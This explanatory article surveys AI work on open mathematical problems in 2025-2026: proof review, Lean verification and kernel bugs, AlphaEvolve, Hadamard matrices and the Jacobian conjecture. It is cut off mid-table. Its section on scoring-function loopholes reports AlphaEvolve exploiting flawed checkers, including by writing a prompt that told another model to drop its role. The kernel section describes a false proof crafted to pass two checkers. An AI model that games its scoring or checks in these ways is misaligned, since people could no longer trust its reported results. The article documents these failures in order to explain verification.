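# AI solutions to open problems in mathematics, 2025 to 2026

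## Open problems, proofs and the AI systems that attempt them

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question to which nobody has published an answer. Computers have helped mathematicians with these problems since the 1970s, mostly by working through more cases than a person could. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have since taken on much more of the work. In May 2025, AI systems built on these models were improving numerical records. By December 2026, they had proved or refuted some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the prime numbers. Anyone with a laptop can confirm some of these results in seconds, but the evidence for others exists only as computer-checked code.

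### How a problem can be settled

A proof derives a statement from accepted facts, step by step, and so covers every case at once. One example concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers above 1 in which no member divides another, such as {4, 6, 9} or the set of all primes. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős showed in 1935 that the sum of 1/(n log n) over the members of a primitive set is always finite, and later asked whether any primitive set gives a larger sum than the primes do. There are infinitely many primitive sets, so checking them one by one could not show that none has a larger sum. Jared Lichtman proved that the primes give the maximum, according to Erdős Problems, a website that collects Erdős's questions.

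One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Pierre de Fermat believed that 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime for every n, and it is prime for n = 0 through 4. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that the next number, 4,294,967,297, equals 641 × 6,700,417.

A construction is an explicit object with a required property, often one that beats a previous record. Erdős and András Sárközy asked how many numbers one can pick from 1 to n so that no sum formed from them divides a different one. Picking greedily gives about log₃ n numbers. Erdős, Sárközy and three colleagues later used the m numbers 2^m − 2^(m−1), 2^m − 2^(m−2), and so on up to 2^m − 1, which gives about log₂ n, or 58% more. For m = 3 the numbers are 4, 6 and 7. Their sums are 4, 6, 7, 10, 11, 13 and 17, none of which divides another.

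Many problems involve finding a quantity, and mathematicians often make progress on them by narrowing the range in which it can lie. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Seven are enough, and in 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not, which raised the lower bound from four to five. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that the answer is therefore 5, 6 or 7, unless it depends on which axioms of set theory one adopts. Such dependence occurs with the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms.

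Counterexamples and constructions are often hard to find but easy to check, which made them natural early targets for AI. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open problems instead call for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős site, said that for many problems, whether they count as solved is "somewhat of a matter of taste" (2026), for example when someone proves a claim for all sufficiently large numbers but not for smaller ones.

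### The lists that serve as yardsticks

Mathematicians have long drawn up lists of open problems. They chose most of the entries before AI could attempt them, so the lists offer a rough measure of what AI has achieved. The most famous list is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in Paris on 24 May 2000 with a prize of $1 million for each. The seven are the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture, the Navier–Stokes equation, P versus NP, the Poincaré conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, and the Yang–Mills theory with its "mass gap". Until the autumn of 2026, only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved, by Grigori Perelman in 2002–2003. Under the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, win general acceptance and be at least two years old before it can earn a prize,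 so no result from autumn 2026 can earn one before autumn 2028.

Stephen Smale's 1998 list has eighteen problems "for the next century", several of which the Clay Institute also chose. Mathematicians had resolved five of the eighteen by August 2026, according to *Q* (2026), a survey of discovery rates published by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. AI helped disprove one of the five, the Jacobian conjecture, with a counterexample in three dimensions.

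The list of 100 open problems on Ben Green's website is narrower and closer to everyday research. Green, a professor at Oxford, works mainly in additive combinatorics, which mixes number theory, analysis and the study of finite structures. METR counted 13 of the problems as resolved between 2019 and 2025, slightly under two a year.

Bloom's list of Erdős problems is by far the largest. He began it in early 2023 for his own use, with a couple of hundred questions scattered across Erdős's papers and letters. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems counted 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, 576 of them resolved. The problems range from famous conjectures to passing remarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom hoped that modern techniques would resolve the obscure ones and leave a core of hard, interesting questions.

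This range makes a raw count of solved Erdős problems a poor measure of difficulty. Each open entry on Erdős Problems carries a disclaimer that the status reflects the owner's current belief and that the literature may already hold a solution. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) borrows an earlier paper's description of what "open" means in practice, which is roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. It gives the example of Problem 707, a conjecture disproved by an example in a 1947 paper by Marshall Hall, decades before Erdős posed it. A problem may also have no known solution because nobody tried hard to find one. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, on the 700 problems then listed as open and concluded that the ones it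 answered had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

People who compile such lists often cannot tell the easy problems from the hard ones. In *Some Open Problems*, Steinerberger warns that some of the questions might be easy and that he does not know which. Other entries on Bloom's list have remained unsolved despite decades of serious work. Adamczewski and Bloom name three that AI has since solved, including the unit distance conjecture, and say that all three were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers.

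### Reasoning models and agents

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further with rewards for working through a problem at length before answering. Given a conjecture, it may write many pages in which it tries small cases, starts an argument, finds a gap and begins again before giving the user a proof.

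An agent puts such a model in a loop with tools, memory and instructions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the usual formula, "agent = model + harness", where the harness is all the software around the model. When the model writes a request in a set format, for example for a literature search, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The model can run calculations and keep notes in files in the same way. Notes matter because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an attempt on an open problem can last for days.

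Most mathematical agents generate a proof, check it and revise it. In Rethlas, an open-source agent that Liu describes in detail, the loop runs as follows:

1. One copy of the model writes a candidate proof, laid out like a paper, with lemmas that lead up to the main theorem.
2. A second copy referees it. This copy starts afresh and sees none of the first one's working, so it is less likely to inherit a mistaken assumption.
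3. The referee returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and hints for repair.
4. The first copy revises, and the cycle repeats until a referee finds no errors and no gaps.

In one of Liu's examples, a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof on its own, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu works on these agents and chose the examples, so they illustrate what a loop can add but don't measure how often it helps. People can also run the loop by hand. Quanta Magazine reports that Liam Price, a hobbyist with some university mathematics who has solved several Erdős problems with AI, pastes each answer into a fresh chat, asks the chatbot to check it, and repeats until he has something that looks workable.

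The weak point is the referee, which is also a language model. In a case Liu describes, three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory manuscript over twelve rounds without finding an error, but a specialised checking agent then found one.

### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

Proof assistants take a stricter approach. Lean, the one that most AI projects use, is a programming language in which people or machines write proofs so that a computer can check every step. The translation of a statement or a proof into such a language is called formalisation. Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

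```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  use k + m
  rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state the theorem. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so `ha` is the assumption that a is twice some number k, and `hb` is the same assumption for b and m. The goal is to find a number n with a + b = 2n. The proof begins after `by`. The two `obtain` lines name the halves of a and b as k and m. The line `use k + m` supplies k + m as n, which leaves the goal a + b = 2(k + m). The last line replaces a by 2k and b by 2m and multiplies out the bracket. Both sides are now 2k + 2m, which finishes the proof. With `k * m` in place of `k + m`, the last line would fail and Lean would report an error.

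Commands such as `use` and `rw` are tactics, small programs that build the full logical proof. Users don't have to trust the tactics, because a small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks the finished proof. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. If the kernel accepts it, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and axioms. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this does not establish that the formal statement matches the original question.

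Most proofs build on earlier results, and a new proof in Lean can cite anything in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics already formalised in Lean. Mathlib covers much of an undergraduate degree and a good deal of graduate material, but research mathematics often relies on theorems it lacks. An AI system must then formalise those theorems too, which Adamczewski and Bloom note can take more work than the argument itself. The system can therefore fail a test in Lean even though its mathematical idea was right.

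### How much of the work the AI did

The phrase "solved by AI" covers very different shares of the work. At one end are autonomous results, in which the AI found the central idea and produced the proof without mathematical guidance from anyone. The best-known case is the unit distance conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

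A result is AI-assisted when people direct the mathematics. The AI's contribution is large if it supplies essential steps in the proof, and small if people have the ideas and use AI to search the literature, test examples or write out a known argument in Lean. Work on a single problem can involve more than one level of AI contribution. According to Feng and colleagues, Aletheia solved Erdős Problem 1051 by itself, and mathematicians then worked with it and another Google model to extend the solution into a research paper.

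*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI, sorted 110 solved problems in a similar way. For 55 of them, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics. For another 36, it credits people but mentions AI assistance, and for the remaining 19 it mentions no AI assistance. These figures depend on what people chose to disclose, and METR warns that a prompt with no mathematics in it can hide the human expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

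### From the four-colour theorem to the 2025 Olympiad

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the claim to a finite number of cases, too many to check by hand, and used a computer to check them. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, by searching through chains of equations. It showed that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Liu regards both as brute force, since the programs followed fixed rules and contributed speed. Learned models added something closer to intuition about where to look. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, paired a language model that writes short programs with code that scores their output.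 It found new cap sets, which are collections of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. This improved the record but left the general question open, so Chen and Jiang (2026) overstate the result in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* when they credit FunSearch with solving the cap set problem. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, applied the same method to many more problems in May 2025.

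These searches needed a score that a computer could calculate, which a written proof does not have. The usual test of whether AI could write proofs was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth 42 points in total. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points, the level of a silver medal. Jiang and colleagues note that the systems did so only after experts had translated the problems into formal languages.

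At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, AI systems no longer needed people to translate the problems into formal language. An experimental reasoning model from OpenAI solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score. The Olympiad certified Google's result, while former medallists graded OpenAI's.

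Both models were general-purpose systems that read a question and wrote out an argument, and the same approach applies to an open problem. Research is harder in other respects. Liu observes that a contest has a fixed syllabus, a large archive of past questions to train on and a guarantee that every problem has a solution. Contest graders also have official solutions, which don't exist for open problems.

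## How a claimed proof is checked

Checking a claimed proof of an open problem requires following the argument itself. Mathematicians can read it, another AI system can review it, or someone can write it in Lean and have Lean's kernel check it. Each method misses different mistakes.

### Expert reading

Most proofs are written in prose, and referees read them line by line before a journal accepts them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls checking such proofs "extremely labor intensive" and gives that as a reason for testing AI systems in Lean instead. AI can also write proofs much faster than experts can read them. The mathematician Henry Cohn has warned that people who post AI-generated solutions without checking them leave the checking to everyone else.

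Experts also miss errors, and sometimes they are unsure of their own proofs. After Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, proved a difficult theorem with Dustin Clausen, he wrote that he still had "some small lingering doubts". According to a presentation by the developers of Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin then formalised the proof in Lean and found that it needed only minor corrections, although the team did not fully understand the argument while working on it. Thomas Hales was confident in his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, but turned to formal proof to convince everyone else, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

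### AI review with OSVerify

An AI reviewer can pass a wrong proof, which wastes an expert's time, or reject a correct one, in which case a discovery may be lost. Correct proofs of open problems are rare, so a reviewer that rejected everything would be right most of the time but would never identify a correct proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the share of correct proofs that a reviewer may reject, such as to 5%. The goal is then to reject as many wrong proofs as possible within that limit.

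Suppose that a fraction p of the candidate proofs are correct, and that the reviewer rejects a fraction r of the wrong ones and a fraction f of the correct ones. For each correct proof that gets through, experts must read on average

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

proofs. If one candidate in twenty is correct and f is 5%, a reviewer that rejects 36% of the wrong proofs leaves about 14 to read for each correct one. At 58%, the number falls to about 9.

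Nie and colleagues built a reviewer called OSVerify on the idea that it is easier to confirm a particular error than to find one. It works as follows:

1. A language model, the proposer, splits the proof into two parts and usually splits each of those again. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in every part, with the full text always available for context.
2. For each suspected error, the proposer names the step and explains why the problem might sink the proof.
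3. A second model, the validator, takes one suspected error at a time and labels it as not real, minor or substantial. In the main tests it did this 16 times per error.
4. OSVerify finds the suspected error that the validator most often called substantial. If the share of such verdicts reaches a set threshold, it rejects the proof.

The main comparison was with voting, in which a model judges the whole proof 16 times and the proof is rejected if the share of "reject" verdicts is high enough. Both methods used the same fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate the case where problems are too hard for the reviewer to solve. The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions rejected when at most 5% of correct solutions were rejected.

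| Method | Putnam100 (contest problems) | Hard2Verify (contest problems) | FirstProof-Eval (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

Even the best version passed more than a third of the wrong research-level proofs. The research set is small, with 59 wrong solutions and 35 correct ones according to Liu. The team chose the threshold that worked best for each method on the same solutions used to score it, which probably makes all these figures somewhat optimistic.

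With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors in real papers. The number theory manuscript that survived twelve rounds of AI review was a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 50 years. OSVerify found an error that the human authors had also missed, and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints, each with a claimed solution to a central problem in its field, and it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision.

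Liu describes an AI-assisted manuscript on a conjecture of Joel Kamnitzer in which OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it.

OSVerify's team ran these tests and picked the papers, and Liu is an author of both OSVerify and the Manin constant paper. The cases are good evidence that OSVerify can find errors that other AI reviewers miss, but much weaker evidence of how many errors it misses, since nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in those papers.

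### Four questions about a Lean proof

A Lean proof avoids this problem because the kernel checks every step. But "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, explains how to interpret the phrase in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His post followed OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard thinks Lean code can provide strong evidence, but only after someone has answered four questions:

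1. Does the formal statement match the original one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Lean community used the same questions to certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

### Statement fidelity

A person has to judge the first question, because the kernel cannot check it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk". Buzzard gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake fairly quickly, because nobody could prove the statement.

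A statement that is accidentally easy to prove is more dangerous. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Lean needs conventions for cases that mathematicians would normally leave undefined. Division by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Here is a short theorem that resembles it, for even numbers from 6 upwards:

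```lean
import Mathlib

theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

In ordinary arithmetic, p + q − n = 0 means that p + q = n, but in Lean's natural numbers it means only that p + q is no larger than n. The proof therefore uses the primes 3 and 3 every time. For n = 20, it relies on 6 − 20 = 0, which is true in Lean. The proof is valid, but it does not establish Goldbach's conjecture.

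In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) tested a statement with the same flaw. All six kernel checks in an online tool correctly accepted the proof. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and 3 + 3 was the right answer for only one of them. Trying a few values by hand, as with n = 20, is an easy way to catch this kind of mistake.

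Checking a formal statement is harder when it depends on definitions that Mathlib lacks. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of extra code, even without a proof. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to check its statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a bad definition had left a real group off the list, for instance, the statement would be false and could not be proved.

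Of the 290 OpenAI results that Buzzard counted as having Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. Mathematicians have also disputed whether the formal statement of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result matches the original problem.

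### Compiling the code and comparing the statement

AI-written Lean projects can be so large that they are hard to compile. The prose proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages, and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling it, and he declined to vouch for the code until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling unfamiliar Lean code can run programs that delete files.

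A new release of Lean can also stop existing files from compiling. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, prompted by Buzzard's post. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release, and thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved.

Buzzard's third question guards against code that proves a different theorem from the one displayed. A project's files might redefine a familiar term or add the desired result as an axiom. To detect this, a person writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file, and a tool called Comparator checks that the submitted project proves exactly that statement. A reader then needs to understand only the short trusted file and the definitions it uses.

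### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. A soundness bug lets it accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to "prove" anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

People knew of very few soundness bugs in Lean until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, so the developers recommend exporting a finished proof as plain data and checking it separately.

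The next bug got past that precaution. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or replace it with three times itself plus one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, explained why in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When handling certain complicated type definitions, the kernel failed to check an argument that was not used anywhere else. Nanoda checked that argument but had an unrelated bug, and the disproof contained an expression chosen to pass both checkers. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that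 the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

The developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a bug report on 28 July. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a cybersecurity model to find several more mistakes in the kernel. Lean's August release notes list five definite soundness bugs, including those found by Hulin and Kumar. Two of the five could affect people who used Comparator without a second checker.

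Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that a second checker helps much. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted, and both had accepted the Collatz proof. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the bugs Selsam had found. That is a good sign, although the bugs came from a deliberate search and not from a false proof submitted in earnest. The Collatz case also required two separate bugs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

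AI agents have shown little sign so far of cheating in this way on their own initiative. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and helped lead the response to the bugs, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Part of the response was to encourage people to write more checkers, on the theory that many independent programs are unlikely to share a mistake. By December 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers, had 36.

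### Checkers that come with a proof

Breitner also wanted a checker with a mathematical proof that it could never accept a false statement. Claude wrote and verified this checker, called con-leche, under Breitner's supervision. According to de Moura, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), it is the first checker for Lean that is written in Lean and proved consistent. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

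The consistency proof translates Lean into set theory. Each type in Lean becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. Lean treats a statement as a type whose objects are its proofs, so a true statement becomes a set with one member and a false statement becomes the empty set. The theorem is that this translation works for every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts. If con-leche accepted a proof of a false statement, that proof would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members.

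This makes con-leche sound *relative to* set theory, meaning the guarantee holds if the axioms of the set theory used in the translation do not contradict one another. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

The guarantee also depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked the consistency proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. It covers con-leche's source code, but not the compiler that turns the code into a working program. To reduce the risk from a compiler error, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share exactly the same error, so it would be very hard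 to get a false proof past both checkers. Both would still accept the imitation Goldbach theorem above, because that theorem is true.

Lean now comes with four additional checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, and a single command runs them all. The size of Lean projects is becoming the main practical difficulty. One already has more than 50 million lines, and some have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current method of running external checkers does not scale to that size.

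## Constructions and counterexamples that a calculation can confirm

Some AI results are objects that anyone can test by calculation, without a referee or proof assistant. These results are the easiest to trust, but they contain little information about the work that produced them.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Like its predecessor FunSearch, AlphaEvolve looks for mathematical objects by writing and rewriting computer programs. It works as follows:

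1. The user supplies a simple starting program and a scoring function, which is code that runs a program and gives its output a number. The user can also add advice in plain English.
2. AlphaEvolve gives some of the better-scoring programs to a language model, which writes altered versions of them.
3. The scoring function runs and scores each new program.
4. The best programs become the starting material for the next round, and the cycle repeats.

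AlphaEvolve changes programs rather than the mathematical objects themselves, partly because good objects often have short descriptions. For most problems, though, it writes programs that search for the object. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow request to a language model can then lead to millions of fast trials.

AlphaEvolve set one of its first records on the kissing number problem, which asks how many non-overlapping spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In eleven dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. If every sphere has radius 1, the centres of the outer spheres lie at distance 2 from the middle, and two spheres overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart. The scoring function added up how far each overlapping pair fell short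 of that distance, so a total of zero meant a valid arrangement. Because computers round decimals, the total only had to fall below about 10⁻²⁰. A short mathematical argument then showed that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

The arrangement proves that the kissing number in eleven dimensions is at least 593. The best known upper bound is 868.

### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in analysis, combinatorics and geometry. The team included Adam Wagner of Google DeepMind and Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8. Some of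 the problems already had solutions, which AlphaEvolve could at best match.

Many of the improvements were tiny. In an Erdős problem about overlapping functions, AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound on a constant from about 0.380927 to 0.380924. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could probably have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team using AlphaEvolve got comparable results in a day or two, often outside their own fields.

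AlphaEvolve also depended on advice from people. One example is its work on difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} works for n = 6, because its differences are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Mathematicians score a set by squaring its size and dividing by n, and lower scores are better. This set scores 16/6, or about 2.667. The previous record, a set of 128 numbers that covers every difference up to 6,166, scored 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat this by itself, but it reached 2.6390 after the team showed it code for a classical construction called a Singer difference set.

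In a problem about sets of points in a finite grid, AlphaEvolve found much better sets once the team told it what size was possible, even though they gave it no method. Georgiev and colleagues report that it always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. The 23 improvements therefore reflect what AlphaEvolve and four mathematicians could do together.

### Loopholes in the scoring function

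A search for higher scores will also find mistakes in the scoring function. The team's first problem involved integrals, which the scoring function could only approximate. AlphaEvolve proposed highly irregular functions that received impossibly high scores because the approximation was badly wrong for them.

A similar failure occurred when the team wanted a polygon in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. The first checker accepted distances that agreed to many decimal places, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same spot. In a logic puzzle, a cheaper language model played characters who might lie. AlphaEvolve got a perfect score by writing a question that told the model to ignore its role and tell the truth.

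Exact arithmetic removes much of this risk, as does a scoring function that gives no credit in doubtful cases. But writing a good checker takes work even for specialists. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Epoch AI removed two problems from its collection of checkable open problems in July 2026 because their checkers could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

### Hadamard matrices

Checking a Hadamard matrix needs only whole-number arithmetic. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which every two rows are orthogonal, meaning that if you multiply the two entries in each column and add up the products, you get 0. Here is one of order 4, with four rows and four columns:

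```
+  +  +  +
+  −  +  −
+  +  −  −
+  −  −  +
```

There are six pairs of rows to check:

| Rows | Sum of products |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 |

Jacques Hadamard studied these matrices because they have the largest determinant possible for a real matrix of their size with entries between −1 and 1. Apart from orders 1 and 2, the order must be a multiple of 4. The proof starts by flipping the signs of whole columns until the first row contains only +1s, which leaves the rows orthogonal. The columns then fall into four types, depending on their signs in rows 2 and 3, and the first three rows can be orthogonal only if each type has the same number of columns.

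The Hadamard conjecture states that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians found one of order 428 in 2005, which left 668 as the smallest order without a known example. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems included order 668, along with a program to check answers.

On 12 August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced Hadamard matrices of order 668 and of the eleven other orders below 2000 for which none had been known: 716, 892, 1132, 1244, 1388, 1436, 1676, 1772, 1916, 1948 and 1964. He had worked with P. Voinov, Saul Reynolds-Haertle and Anthropic's Claude, according to the blog post *New Hadamard matrices* (2026). The announcement consisted of a long string of signs and a short program to assemble them into matrices. To check the matrix of order 668, a computer repeats the calculation above for 222,778 pairs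 of rows, which takes a moment. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues verified the matrices for all twelve orders in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (2026).

The announcement did not explain how the team found the matrices, so Egan and colleagues studied the matrices for clues. A matrix of order 668 has 446,224 entries, far too many to choose one at a time. All twelve matrices use a known layout, the Goethals–Seidel array, built from four blocks. At order 668, each row of a block is the row above shifted by one place, so the first row determines the whole block. Each block has 166 rows, and a border four entries wide completes the matrix. That leaves only 4 × 166 = 664 signs to choose, plus the border. At order 1964, extra symmetry reduces the number of choices to 284.

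In five of the matrices, the sequences of signs also have unusually flat spectra, meaning all their frequencies are almost equally strong. Egan and colleagues estimated that at most one in 2⁵⁷ comparable solutions would be so flat by chance, so the search at those orders probably covered only such sequences. At orders 668 and 716 they found no sign of either shortcut. The layout was known, so any new idea was probably in the search. The matrices do not show whether Claude came up with that idea or only wrote code for it.

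The general conjecture remains open because each matrix settles only one of infinitely many orders. Egan and colleagues found matrices at sixteen further orders themselves. They list 95 orders up to 10,000 for which no matrix is known, and the smallest is 2396.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Alpöge used another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps.

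A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns the same number of values, each given by a polynomial. For example, F(x, y) = (x, y + x²) is a polynomial map, and the map (x, y − x²) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant is the determinant of the matrix of a map's partial derivatives. Where it is not zero, the map sends distinct nearby points to different places. The Jacobian conjecture was that if this determinant is a nonzero constant for a polynomial map over the complex numbers, then another polynomial map undoes it. This is easy to prove in one variable, because a polynomial whose derivative is a nonzero constant has the form ax + b with a ≠ 0.

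Alpöge's counterexample has three variables and degree 7. It sends (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The first calculation shows that no map can undo this one, because it sends different points to the same place. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term vanishes except the z in f₁, so the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

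- f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The output is again (−1/4, 0, 0). A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also goes there.

The second calculation shows that the determinant is always −2. Expanding it along the column of derivatives with respect to z gives three terms. When z = 0, each term is a polynomial in w = xy, with these coefficients:

| | 1 | w | w² | w³ | w⁴ | w⁵ | w⁶ |
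|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
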